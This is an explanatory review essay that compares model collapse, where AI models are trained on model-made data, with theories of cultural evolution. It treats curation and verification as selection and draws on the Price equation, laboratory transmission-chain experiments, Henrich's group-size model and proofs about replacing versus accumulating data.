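# Curation and verification as selection when AI models train on model-made data

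## Training on model output, and what selection means in theories of culture

Language models and image generators are statistical models trained on very large collections of text or pictures. People made nearly all of the training data for the first such systems, but models now produce a growing share of public text and pictures. Developers also generate training data on purpose, because the supply of unused human data is shrinking, as Xie and Hu point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026).

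Researchers disagree about the effects of training models on model output. In some experiments and proofs, models lose variety and accuracy with each round. In others they hold steady or even improve, mostly where someone kept the original data or checked the new data before using it. People also copy culture from one generation to the next, with many errors, yet human culture has built up knowledge over thousands of years. Theories of cultural evolution explain this largely by selection, meaning that people copy some things more than others. The question is whether choosing and checking model output lets AI models build up knowledge in the same way.

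### How the loop runs

After a model generates text or images, people or software filter the output. A person may publish one draft and delete the others, a search engine may rank some pages too low for anyone to find, or a script may discard code that fails its tests. The next model trains on what remains and generates new output, and the cycle repeats. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, describes public text this way, with later models learning from a record that earlier models and filters have both altered.

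Recursive training means training each generation of a model partly or wholly on data that earlier generations produced. The term covers models that start from nothing as well as models that a developer fine-tunes, that is, trains a little further on a smaller set. Data that a model generated is synthetic. Real data comes from people or from measurement of the world. Xie and Hu write the mixture at each round as a weighted sum, where λ is the share of synthetic data:

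training data = (1 − λ) × human data + λ × output of the current model

The formula doesn't specify what happens to older output. Researchers usually either discard the earlier data at each generation, which is called replacement, or keep it and add the new data, which is called accumulation. Suppose a loop starts with 1,000 human documents and each model adds 1,000 of its own. Under replacement, the second model sees no human documents. Under accumulation, once nine models have contributed, the human documents make up only a tenth of the collection, but all 1,000 are still there. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call replacement highly unrealistic, because people don't delete the internet's existing data after training a model. They also describe an intermediate arrangement, in which all the data accumulates but each model trains on a sample of it.

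Curation is any choice of which outputs stay in the record that later models learn from. It need not be deliberate. A writer who asks a chatbot for five versions of a paragraph and posts the best one has curated, even if nobody meant the result as training data. A filter is a rule, person or model that accepts or rejects individual outputs. A verifier is a filter that judges whether an output is correct, such as a proof checker, a test suite or another model acting as judge. A filter that favours polished or popular text is not a verifier, and the text it accepts may be false.

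### What collapses in model collapse

Model collapse is a progressive loss of diversity or accuracy over generations of recursive training. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the term famous with retraining experiments that *Nature* published in 2024. The definition above is broad because the literature has no single narrow one. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 earlier publications by hand and counted eight definitions in use. Three concern the model's error on real data: it rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without bound. Four concern what the model generates: its variance shrinks towards zero, distinct clusters blur or vanish, rare cases drop out, or outputs appear that the real data would never contain. The last concerns scaling, meaning how much a model improves as its training set grows.

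Two of these losses matter most for a comparison with culture. Loss of diversity means the range of outputs narrows, usually because rare outputs disappear first. Loss of accuracy means error increases on real data or on problems with a right answer. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone, and they can have different causes even within one experiment.

The simplest mathematical case of training on model output is to fit a bell curve to a set of numbers, draw the same quantity of new numbers from the curve, discard the old ones, and repeat. The fitted curve narrows over the rounds, so the numbers become less diverse. The expected distance between the fitted curve and the original also grows without limit, so the curve becomes less accurate. Schaeffer and colleagues split this distance into its parts and find that it grows because the centre of the curve drifts at random,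 not because the curve narrows.

Researchers can read the same result correctly and still disagree about whether it shows collapse, because they define collapse differently. In one well-known experiment with synthetic faces, a generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, called this collapse because the error had risen. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same figure as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

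### Culture as a second inheritance

The mathematical study of cultural evolution rests on two books, by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman (1981) and by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1985). Both applied the tools of population genetics to beliefs, skills and habits. Boyd and Richerson called their version dual inheritance. According to *Light Will be Thrown* (2016), they improved on earlier models by treating culture as an inheritance system of its own, transmitted through imitation and language, rather than only as something that feeds back on genes.

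People get genes only from their two parents, but they can get a recipe from a parent, a neighbour, a teacher or a book. Genetic and cultural inheritance also affect each other. Dairy farming is a cultural invention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* gives it as the likely reason the genetic ability to digest milk in adulthood became more common in some human populations.

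Cultural and natural selection can also favour opposite outcomes. In the nineteenth century, Italian women went from having about five children to having about two. Natural selection could hardly have favoured this, since most of these women could have raised more than two healthy children. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman explained the change by learning from peers and from the older generation. In their model, small families spread only if women were disposed to take up the new preference while it was still rare, a condition that is not obvious without the mathematics. If women had simply adopted whichever preference was most common around them, small families would never have spread.

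### Drift, selection and biased transformation

Cultural drift, one of three forces that change what a culture contains, is change by chance. A word can die out because the few people who used it happened not to pass it on. For text, Riis calculates that if a word makes up a share p of the record and the next batch contains M words, the chance that the word is missing from the batch is (1 − p)^M. For a word that occurs once in 10,000 and a batch of 10,000 words, this is about 37 per cent. Nothing selects against the word, and its expected frequency doesn't change. But if each batch replaces the last, a word missing from one batch is lost permanently.

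Selection is change that happens because people keep or copy some variants more often than others on account of a property those variants have. Boyd and Richerson called this biased transmission, and much of the literature still does. People may copy whoever has prestige, because it is easier to see who is successful than why. They may prefer certain content, such as gossip or anything disgusting. They may also conform, which in this field means adopting the majority's variant with a probability higher than its share of the population. If 70 per cent of a population eats with chopsticks, a conformist learner takes up chopsticks with a probability above 70 per cent. Conformity is therefore selection for being common, and it removes rare variants faster than drift would.

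In biased transformation, by contrast, learners alter what they copy in a consistent direction. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, cites experiments on blood-letting, a treatment that many unconnected societies have invented. When people retold stories about accidental cuts, some of the stories became stories about blood-letting as a cure, without anyone having to choose that version over another. *Culture without copying or selection* distinguishes biased transformation from ordinary copying error, in which no direction is more likely than another, and adds that the favoured direction need not be an improvement.

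Selection and biased transformation can produce the same trend. Mesoudi simulated a population whose members each hold a trait with a value between 0 and 100, starting near 10. In the runs with selection, individuals sometimes copied whoever had the highest value. In the runs with biased transformation, they copied at random, but their errors tended to increase the value. The trait ended near 100 in both cases. Selection worked faster in larger populations, because they contain more variation to choose from, while biased transformation worked at the same speed regardless of population size. We therefore can't tell from a trend in a body of text alone whether somebody's choices or the copying process produced it.

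In the Boyd and Richerson tradition, "transmission bias" is a form of selection, but in discussions of the Price equation it refers to differences between parents and offspring, which is nearly the opposite. Calling the first "selection" and the second "biased transformation" avoids the confusion.

### The ratchet

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many animals learn from each other, but it is clear only in humans that skills become steadily more effective over generations. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only forward. Someone improves a tool, others copy it faithfully enough to keep the improvement, and the next improvement starts from there. In *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, Cox and Adams (2026) follow Richerson and Boyd in describing all cultural evolution as ratchet-like, with better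 ideas spreading selectively and displacing worse ones.

Violins show that the ratchet can work without much insight from anyone. The sound holes in violins and their ancestors were round in the tenth century, and by the eighteenth they had become f-shaped, which carries sound far better. Mesoudi reports a statistical study that found the changes were so small and gradual that they could have come from ordinary imperfections in workmanship. Makers then copied the instruments that happened to sound good. In the early nineteenth century, two makers tried to improve the design using scientific principles, but both of their versions sounded worse.

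A second simulation by Mesoudi shows how selective copying and biased errors affect whether a group keeps improved skills. Three groups of ten individuals can learn several lines of skills, each with five levels that must be learned in order. They can also adopt an intuitive but useless practice, and copying errors can be biased towards it. When individuals copy at random and errors are biased, someone occasionally discovers a better skill, but the group soon loses it and returns to the useless practice. When individuals copy the most successful member of their group and errors are unbiased, each group reaches the top level of a line. When they copy the most successful member but errors are biased, skills build up for a while and then fall back.

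Even with faithful copying, selection has no effect if every variant in a population is the same. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a study of artificial agents that imitate experts, identifies variation in behaviour as what such agents still need for a ratchet once they have inheritance and some selection of knowledge. Loss of diversity therefore matters even to someone who cares only about accuracy.

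### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price found a way to divide any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to change during copying. Let z be the trait of interest, measured for each item in the first generation, and let w be the number of copies that the item leaves in the next. Then

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean(w) + E(w × change in z) / mean(w)

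The first term represents selection. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when items with a high z tend to leave more copies. The second term measures how z changes during copying, with more weight on items that leave more copies. E is the average over all the original items, and "change in z" is the difference in z between an item and its copies.

Price meant the equation to be general. In *Cultural selection*, Lewens recounts Price's example of a shopper picking apples from a batch. The apples have no offspring, but if the redder ones are more likely to end up in the basket, the shopper has selected for redness. If the chosen apples then rot on the way home, that change belongs in the equation's second term. Filtering model output is much like picking the apples, and a model's imperfect reproduction of the chosen text is like the rotting.

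For example, if four documents have quality scores (z) of 1, 2, 3 and 4, their mean score is 2.5. A filter keeps the best two, and the next generation uses each of them twice, so the values of w are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with a mean of 1. The average of w times z is (0 + 0 + 6 + 8) / 4 = 3.5. Subtracting the product of the two means, 1 × 2.5, leaves a covariance of 1.0, which is the amount selection adds to the mean score. If every copy is also 0.6 worse than its original, the copying term is −0.6, and the mean score rises by only 0.4, to 2.9.

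A filter that picks two documents at random has no such effect on average. The selection terms for the six possible pairs range from −1.0 to +1.0 and average zero, so the mean falls by 0.6 on average. In any single round, though, the random filter has a one-in-six chance of picking the best two documents, which raises the mean by 0.4, as the good filter does. This chance effect is called drift, and it appears in the same term of the equation as selection. Telling them apart requires many repetitions or knowledge of how the filter works.

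The mean can fall even when the filter makes the right choice every time. Selection adds 1.0 point, so if copying lowers the mean by 1.2 points instead of 0.6, the mean falls by 0.2 overall. The break-even point is a copying loss of 1.0.

In the first case, the gain doesn't last. After one round the four documents score 2.4, 2.4, 3.4 and 3.4. The filter again keeps the best two, which adds only 0.5 to the mean this time, while copying takes away 0.6, so the mean slips to 2.8. All four documents are now identical, so selection adds nothing in the third round and the mean drops to 2.2, which is lower than where it started. The filter works as well as before, but it has used up the variation, and copying in this example supplies none. A loop that keeps improving needs a source of new variants, some of them better than anything already in the record.

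The equation is a limited guide to causes. It works for any trait that can be measured in both generations, so a filter that favors long answers will show up as strong selection for length, whether or not length is a good thing. The simple form also assumes that every item in the new generation descends from the old one, which is false when fresh real data is added. Mesoudi also cautions that the second term equals transformation alone only when selection is weak and does not depend on how common a variant is.

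### The proposed mapping

With these pieces in place, the comparison between AI models and human culture can take the form of a hypothesis.

| Theory of culture | Recursive training |
|---|---|
| Culture: what people pass on by learning | Public text and other shared training data |
| Genes: the other channel of inheritance | Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts |
| Selection | Curation |
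| Drift | Chance loss when a model trains on a finite sample |
| Biased transformation | Consistent changes that a model makes to what it reproduces |
| Migration | Fresh real data |

Drift is the best established of the parts of this table that already have a literature. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) likens the disappearance of rare words to the loss of gene variants in the Wright-Fisher model, the standard account of genetic drift, in which each generation is a random sample of the last. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that a minimal learner retrained on its parent's output follows the Wright-Fisher model exactly, with verified real data corresponding to immigrants. Gilestro also counts averaging two models' weights as one way that models leave descendants, which gives some support to treating weights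 as a channel.

Riis's work is the closest match to the row on curation. His mathematical model separates drift from selection, which happens through publication, ranking and verification. In the model, the outcome depends on what the filter selects for. He uses n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, and does not claim that modern language models obey the same equations. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) presents the larger idea that people and AI systems together might produce a data stream from which AI could develop a cumulative culture, and names collapse as the danger. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as an open question whether AI is a third form of evolution, alongside genetic and cultural evolution.

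Some practices do not fit neatly into one row. Developers can set a model's temperature, a parameter that controls how far it favours likely words over unlikely ones. Xie and Hu note that a low setting removes rare expressions from the output, and so from the next training set. This resembles conformity, a form of selection, if we count individual words, but it is biased transformation if we count whole documents, because the model makes the change while copying. The row on weights is weaker still, since developers fit weights to the text, and the two channels may be the same.

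The hypothesis makes predictions that could fail. Loops without a filter should lose rare variants first, at a rate that depends on sample size. Filtered loops should improve only where the gain from filtering exceeds the loss from copying, and should stall when variation runs out. A filter that favors something other than quality, such as a style, an error or a value, should make that trait accumulate just as reliably. If loops with an accurate filter decay as fast as loops with a random one, even when copying losses are small and variation is plentiful, then curation is not acting as selection.

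## How selective copying preserves skills in human groups: experiments and models

Psychologists test the effects of selection in the laboratory with transmission chains, in which each learner's output becomes the next learner's input. They compare chains that include some form of selection with chains that have none, which nobody can do with the history of a real culture. Their results give a standard for judging loops in which AI models train on model-made data.

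### Chains without selection

Iterated learning is learning from someone who learned in the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where it leads if the learners are Bayesian in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible hypothesis, and updates those probabilities using the evidence. The prior need not be innate, because it covers everything that makes one hypothesis easier to adopt than another, including memory limits and experience with other subjects.

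In their model, each learner sees data from the previous learner, picks a hypothesis about what produced the data, and uses it to generate data for the next. All learners share the same prior, and each picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability given the data. Under these assumptions the chain converges to the prior, meaning that after enough learners, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals its prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

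The core of the proof is short. Suppose one learner's hypothesis h already follows the prior P(h), and let P(d) be the overall probability that this learner produces data d. The next learner picks h with probability P(d | h)P(h) / P(d). Averaging over all possible data gives

Σ P(d) × P(d | h)P(h) / P(d) = P(h) × Σ P(d | h) = P(h)

The last sum equals 1 because it covers every possible set of data. So if one learner's hypotheses are distributed according to the prior, the next learner's are too. By standard results on random sequences, the chain converges to the prior from any starting point, as long as learners can sometimes move from any hypothesis to any other.

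Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages that agree on half the objects. Suppose learners start with a 60 per cent prior probability on the first language, speakers make errors 5 per cent of the time, and each learner hears one remark about one object. If the chain starts with a speaker of the second language, their equations give the next learner a 36 per cent chance of speaking the first. The chance rises to 50 per cent for the following learner and eventually settles at 60 per cent.

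If learners always adopt the most probable language instead of picking at random, then with the same numbers the first language reaches 95 per cent in the long run. Any prior between 50 and 95 per cent leads to that same figure, so a mild preference for one language can make it nearly universal.

Neither version involves selection, because no learner compares two sources or rejects anything. Learners shift what they copy toward their prior, which is biased transformation. Each learner sees only the latest output, so each new output in these chains replaces the one before it.

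People behave much as the theorem predicts. At the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, 288 psychology students in 32 chains of nine learned to match the height of one bar to the width of another. The first person in each chain trained on a rising straight line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs, and each later person trained on the previous person's test answers. Earlier research had shown that people find the rising line easiest to learn, and 28 of the 32 chains ended there. Eight of those had started there, so 20 of the 24 chains that started with something else switched to the rising line. Three chains ended on the falling line and one never settled.

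### Easy to learn, or useful to a listener

Convergence of this kind can look like improvement. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) asked people to learn an "alien" language of written names for 27 pictures, which showed three shapes in three colours, moving in one of three ways. The first learner in each chain received random names. Every learner studied about half the pictures and then named all 27, and those answers became the language for the next learner. Participants believed they were copying the language as best they could, and none guessed that it came from another participant.

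Over ten generations the languages became far easier to learn, but they did so by losing words. The four chains started with 27 distinct names each and finished with 2, 4, 5 and 4. Towards the end of some chains, people reproduced every name exactly, including the names of pictures they had never seen. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally was *tuge* and everything that spiralled was *poi*. A learner can guess the name of an unseen picture in such a language, but a listener who hears *tuge* can't tell which of nine pictures the speaker means. Carr et al. (2017) describe the extreme case, a degenerate language, which no longer distinguishes any meanings. Accurate copying is therefore weak evidence that a chain has preserved the language it started with.

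In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues added a filter. If a name in the training set applied to several pictures, they kept one of those pictures at random and removed the rest before the next learner began. Four new chains finished with 16, 12, 12 and 23 names. The languages still became easier to learn, and in one chain the names came to consist of three parts, for colour, shape and movement. The filter removed ambiguity but did not directly reward this structure, which came from the learners, who still had to guess names they hadn't seen.

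Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, replaced the artificial filter with conversation. In one condition, as Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) describe it, pairs of people used a language together and then passed it to a new pair. In the other, the same people kept talking with no newcomers. Languages became structured when they had to both work in conversation and be learned by new people. Without newcomers, people kept separate, unrelated names. The earlier chains show what happens when a language only has to be learnable.

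### Choosing whom to copy

The experimenters did the filtering in the 2008 experiment, but Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues let the learners do the selecting in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022). Each participant saw six images and had to discover their hidden order by comparing two at a time. If a pair was in the wrong order, the images swapped places. Participants earned more for using fewer comparisons.

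The 3,450 participants formed 20 populations, each with 12 generations of 15 people. The first generation worked alone. Later participants could learn from up to three people, whom they picked from a sample of eight in the previous generation. The populations came in ten pairs. The two populations in a pair shared a first generation and differed only in whether learners could see how well each of the eight had performed.

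The two dominant methods were selection sort and gnome sort. Selection sort (the name has nothing to do with cultural selection) compares the first image with each of the others, then the second with each of those after it, and so on. It always takes 15 comparisons and always works. Gnome sort compares neighbours and moves an image back through the row until a pair fails to swap, then returns to where that sweep began. It sometimes needs only five comparisons, but each step depends on the result of the one before, so people found it harder to describe, learn and use. Of the 150 people in the first generations, 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort.

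| Condition | Mean score, generations 2–12 | Mean score, generations 9–12 | Most common method in late generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores hidden | 0.40 | 0.43 | Selection sort, in 9 of 10 populations |
| Scores visible | 0.49 | 0.51 | Gnome sort, in 8 of 10 populations |

People in the first generation scored an average of 0.33 out of 1. Selection sort spread early in both conditions. When learners could see scores, it began to decline after the third generation, and by the last two generations more than half of all participants used gnome sort. When learners could not see scores, complex methods often died out. The same pattern appeared across ten pairs of populations, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

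Gnome sort was hard to copy even when learners could see scores. Of the people who learned from a high performer, 65 per cent failed to become one. A high performer therefore needs nearly three learners on average to produce one successor, not counting people who rediscover the method on their own. When learners can see scores, more of them study the high performers, and the extra learners make up for the failures.

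Random copying also helped, since even the populations with hidden scores improved modestly on their first generation. In a follow-up, people who practised alone for 52 rounds, the combined total for four generations, outperformed the learners with hidden scores but not those with visible ones. So groups can accumulate some skill without selection as long as the skill is easy to pass on, but selection mattered for the method that was both better and harder to learn.

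### When the best solution is unintuitive

In *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, Thompson and Griffiths (2021) found a case in which feedback on success was not enough. Their experiment had 100 chains of ten people, who designed virtual arrowheads by setting a length and a width, and scored up to 1,000 calories on a virtual hunt. Each person saw the previous person's arrowhead for three seconds, rebuilt it from memory, tested four variations and submitted a final design, which went to the next person. The chains were split evenly among four environments that differed only in which arrowhead scored best.

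Another 250 people rebuilt arrowheads without scores. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem implies that their designs should reveal the prior that people bring to the task, and these designs centred on a medium-sized arrowhead. The scored chains averaged 950 calories when the best design was close to this intuitive one and 856 when it was furthest away. The chains stopped improving after the third generation, before reaching the best design.

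Thompson and Griffiths had predicted this with a model in which each learner's memory pulls a design towards intuition and each learner's testing pushes it towards a higher score. The chain settles where the two balance:

long-run design = μ + β(θ* − μ)

Here μ is the intuitive design, θ* is the best one, and β lies between 0 and 1. β approaches 1 when people copy accurately or have only weak biases, and it rises when they innovate faster or when the reward for improvement is steeper. In the experiment, β was about one third for both length and width, so the chains covered about a third of the distance from the intuitive design to the best one. Simulated learners with no bias, who tried four nearby designs and passed on the best, reached the optimum in every environment.

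Nobody in these chains could choose whom to copy, and Thompson and Griffiths say it's unknown whether such a choice would counteract the bias or amplify it. The sorting experiment is some evidence that choosing can help, because selection kept a method that people found hard to learn. But gnome sort was already present in the first generation. If every arrowhead in a population is close to the same intuitive design, there is little variation to select from.

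Learners can also select without seeing anyone's score, if they have evidence of their own. Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*, propose that people pick a random member of the previous generation, check that person's belief against what they have seen, and accept it or try someone else. Suppose half of a large population believes that a gemstone is of a certain type, and a laboratory test comes up positive 60 per cent of the time if they are right and 30 per cent if they are wrong. After one positive test, learners accept the belief twice as readily as its opposite, so two thirds of the next generation hold it. A second positive test raises the share to 80 per cent in the following generation. An ideal reasoner who started undecided and saw both tests would also be 80 per cent confident, although no member of the group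 saw more than one.

Hardy and colleagues tested the idea on 600 people, in three groups of ten generations, and found that it fitted a substantial part of the data. Their chains differ crucially from those of Griffiths and Kalish because every generation receives new evidence from the world. With that evidence, selection can build up knowledge that no single learner has.

### Group size and the loss of skills

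Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, asked how many people a group needs to keep a difficult skill. In his model every learner tries to copy the most skilled of N people. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better. Let a be the typical shortfall of a copy, and b the spread of results around it. Then

expected change in mean skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

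The logarithm of N appears because the best person tends to stand further above the average in a larger group. The constant 0.577 comes from the probability distribution that Henrich assumed for copying results. In the Price equation, the gain from selection has to exceed the loss from copying.

The group's skill level holds steady when ln N = a/b − 0.577. If a is five times b, the threshold is about 83 people. A group of 50 would lose about 0.5b of skill per generation, while a group of 1,000 would gain about 2.5b. Harder skills need much larger groups. If a is eight times b, the threshold rises to about 1,700 people. A small group can therefore keep its simple skills while its complicated ones decay.

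Group size helps in this model only because of selection. If learners copied someone at random, the ln N term would disappear, and at a/b = 5 a group of any size would lose about 4.4b of skill per generation.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia after the last ice age. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and caught fish but later stopped doing both. Henrich argued that isolation had left too few people learning from one another to maintain the most demanding skills. Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, objected that the toolkit suited the island's conditions, and that environmental risk explains the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools better than population size does. Henrich replied that Read had misunderstood the model.

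Ten years later, Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues (2016) reopened the dispute in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argued that people in small societies often learn from their parents rather than from the best practitioner, and that the archaeological record does not support the predicted link between population size and cultural complexity. Henrich and several co-authors replied that the theory concerns how many people share information, which a headcount may not capture. That is a fair reading of the model, but it makes the Tasmanian case harder to test. Nobody can now measure a, b or the number of people who learned from one another, so the case is better treated as a possible example of the mechanism than as evidence for it.

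Experiments on group size are also inconclusive. Maxime Derex and colleagues reported in 2013 that group size influences cultural complexity, while Nicolas Fay and colleagues reported in 2019 that a larger population can inhibit cultural accumulation. In *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2021) treat the rate of innovation as depending on a society's size, how well connected it is and how faithfully its members pass on information.

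Henrich's equation also lets a group above the threshold improve forever. Mesoudi's *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* suggests that the more a culture knows, the longer each new generation takes to learn it, until nobody has time to add anything. In Henrich's terms, *a* would grow as skills improved, and a group of 1,000 would stop improving once *a* reached about 7.5 times *b*.

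Copying can undermine accumulation in another way. *From information free riding to information sharing* (2025) describes how copiers outperform inventors, and may replace them, because inventing takes more time and effort than copying. If everyone copies, the group produces nothing new.

### From the laboratory to real cultures

Laboratory chains can establish causes in a way that archaeology cannot. The paired populations in the sorting experiment began with the same people's solutions, so the visible scores are the best explanation for the difference between the populations. But this control requires simplified settings. Most participants in the arrowhead study finished in under five minutes, and Thompson and Griffiths measured the biases of one group of American online workers, not of people in general.

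The experimenters also fixed the problems in advance. They knew the best solution to each one, and success meant getting closer to it. Derex (2021), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, argues that not every kind of accumulation leads to a culture like ours, which depends on gradually putting more natural phenomena to use. A group that gets better at sorting six images has not done that, so *cumulative* may mean much less in the title of a laboratory study than in a history of technology.

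Real cultures also change for reasons that have little to do with whom people copy. *Beyond social learning* (2021) lists status differences, how often people interact, and the mental abilities behind innovation. Showing that selective copying can preserve a skill therefore does not tell us how much of any particular tradition it explains.

Finally, learners in the sorting experiment saw either accurate scores or none, so the experiment does not show how inaccurate the scores can be before selection fails to preserve the better method. Outside the laboratory, people often have to infer skill from wealth, confidence or reputation, all of which can mislead them.

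## Proofs about loops without selection: loss under replacement, stability under accumulation

A training loop with no filter is the baseline for judging what selection adds. For simple models, mathematicians can work out what such a loop does without training anything. The outcome depends mainly on whether old data stays in the training set and whether new real data keeps arriving.

### How a bell curve narrows

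A short calculation shows how fast a bell curve narrows under replacement. Let σ² be the curve's variance, the average squared distance of its numbers from the centre, and let n be each generation's sample size. Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the curve that makes the observed numbers most probable. The fitted curve's centre is the sample average, and its variance is the average squared distance of the sampled numbers from that average.

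This variance is slightly too small. Measured from the true centre, the squared distances would average σ². But the sample's own average lies closer to the sample than the true centre does, and its squared error is σ²/n on average. The fitted variance falls short by that amount:

expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (n − 1)/n

Every generation repeats the loss, so after t generations the expected variance is σ² × ((n − 1)/n)^t. Larger samples slow the loss but don't stop it. After 100 generations, about 37 per cent of the variance is left with n = 100, and about 99 per cent with n = 10,000.

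Statisticians often correct the shortfall by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the expected variance constant, but the curve still collapses. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* that the expected standard deviation, the square root of the variance, shrinks by a constant factor per generation. With n = 100, it falls to about 78 per cent of its starting value after 100 generations. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and the product of many such factors is usually low. For example, a fall of 50 per cent followed by a rise of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the original value. A few chains become very wide and keep the average up, while nearly all the others narrow towards a point.

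The divisor also determines whether the error in the curve's centre grows without limit. The centre moves at random in each generation, by an amount that depends on the current width. With the corrected divisor, its expected squared error grows by σ²/n each generation. With the uncorrected divisor, the steps shrink as the curve narrows, and the expected squared error never exceeds σ².

### Rare words and fair games

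Riis proves a matching result for a model based only on word frequencies. In each generation, M words drawn from the current frequencies replace a fraction a of the record. If a word's current share is p, its expected share in the next generation is also p, with variance a²p(1 − p)/M. When a = 1, the new batch replaces the whole record, and the process is exactly the Wright-Fisher model of genetic drift.

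Riis's simulations used batches of 120,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A word that makes up one token in 100,000 appears 1.2 times per batch on average, but by the formula (1 − p)^M it has about a 30 per cent chance of not appearing in a given batch.

A word's expected share can stay constant while words keep vanishing because the shares of the surviving words grow. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows that under full replacement a single item eventually fills the entire record, and each item's chance of being that one equals its starting share. The word in our example has one chance in 100,000 of filling the record, and otherwise it disappears.

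Under full replacement, words lose variety at the same rate as the bell curve. If we mark each word in the record 1 if it is the rare word and 0 otherwise, the marks have variance p(1 − p). Riis's formula implies that this variance is multiplied on average by (M − 1)/M each generation. If each batch replaces only half of the record, the loss per generation is a quarter as large, but it continues.

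Jangjoo and colleagues extend the argument to exponential families, a large class of statistical models that includes the bell curve and the word-frequency model. With maximum likelihood fitting, the next sample's average features are expected to equal the current ones, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who keeps betting until no bet is possible ends up with nothing or the whole bank. Similarly, the model stops changing only when its outputs no longer differ in the features used to fit it. Expected variety falls faster in models with more parameters.

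Phrases are more fragile than single words, because any phrase is at most as common as its rarest word. Riis trained a model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction to predict each word from the two before it, then ran the loop for ten generations. As rare contexts vanished, the model had to predict from shorter ones, so its text stayed fluent but became more generic. Riis also shows that the drift disappears if the corpus is infinitely large. An enormous range of word patterns can then carry over exactly from one generation to the next, so the loss comes entirely from finite sampling.

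A low temperature setting causes a different kind of loss. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, prove that if a model exaggerates its likely outputs each time, a single output comes to dominate the data from almost any starting point. This is biased transformation rather than drift, because the change always goes in the same direction and a larger sample wouldn't cancel it out.

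### Why keeping the data limits the error

The best-known proof about accumulation comes from Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. It concerns linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d features. The first model learns its weights from T real examples whose labels contain random noise. It then relabels the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model trains on the new labels. Let B be the first model's expected squared error, beyond the noise that no model could predict. After n generations:

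error under replacement = B × n

error under accumulation = B × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved the first formula. The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times B under replacement and 1.63 times B under accumulation.

The difference comes from each new batch's share of the training data. Under replacement, the latest batch is the entire training set, so its noise reaches the next model at full strength and adds to the errors already there. Under accumulation, the tenth batch is a tenth of the data, so its noise moves the model's weights a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error. Later batches add even less, and the total stays bounded even though the share of real data falls towards zero.

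Part of the benefit comes from having more data. If each generation discards the old data but makes the nth synthetic dataset n times as large as the first, the terms in the sum become 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The error then reaches about 5.2 times B after 100 generations and keeps growing very slowly. In some models, enlarging the datasets faster can stop the error from growing, but the rate needed depends on the kind of error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) considers a case where every generation errs slightly in the same direction.

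In that case, growing the sample size only slightly faster than the number of generations is not enough, because consistent errors add up instead of partly cancelling as random ones do. Growing it faster than the square of the number of generations is enough.

Accumulation helps the bell curve in the same way. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves that a loop that starts with n real numbers and keeps all its data loses at most 2/n of its expected variance, however long it runs. With 100 real numbers, at least 98 per cent of the variance remains, compared with 37 per cent after 100 generations of replacement.

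### Tests on stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ran the loop with neural networks, training language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each new model was trained from scratch, either on the previous model's stories alone (replacement) or on all the stories so far (accumulation). Under replacement, models of every size got worse at predicting unseen stories, and by the eighth generation one was producing made-up words such as "possibilitant". Under accumulation, later models did as well as the first or better.

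The gains under accumulation may only reflect longer training, because later models had larger datasets. But dataset size doesn't explain the whole difference between the two methods. When the researchers discarded the old stories and generated enough new ones to match the accumulated total, the models still got worse, but more slowly. The "real" data in this experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the test shows that a loop can preserve its starting material, whether or not people wrote it.

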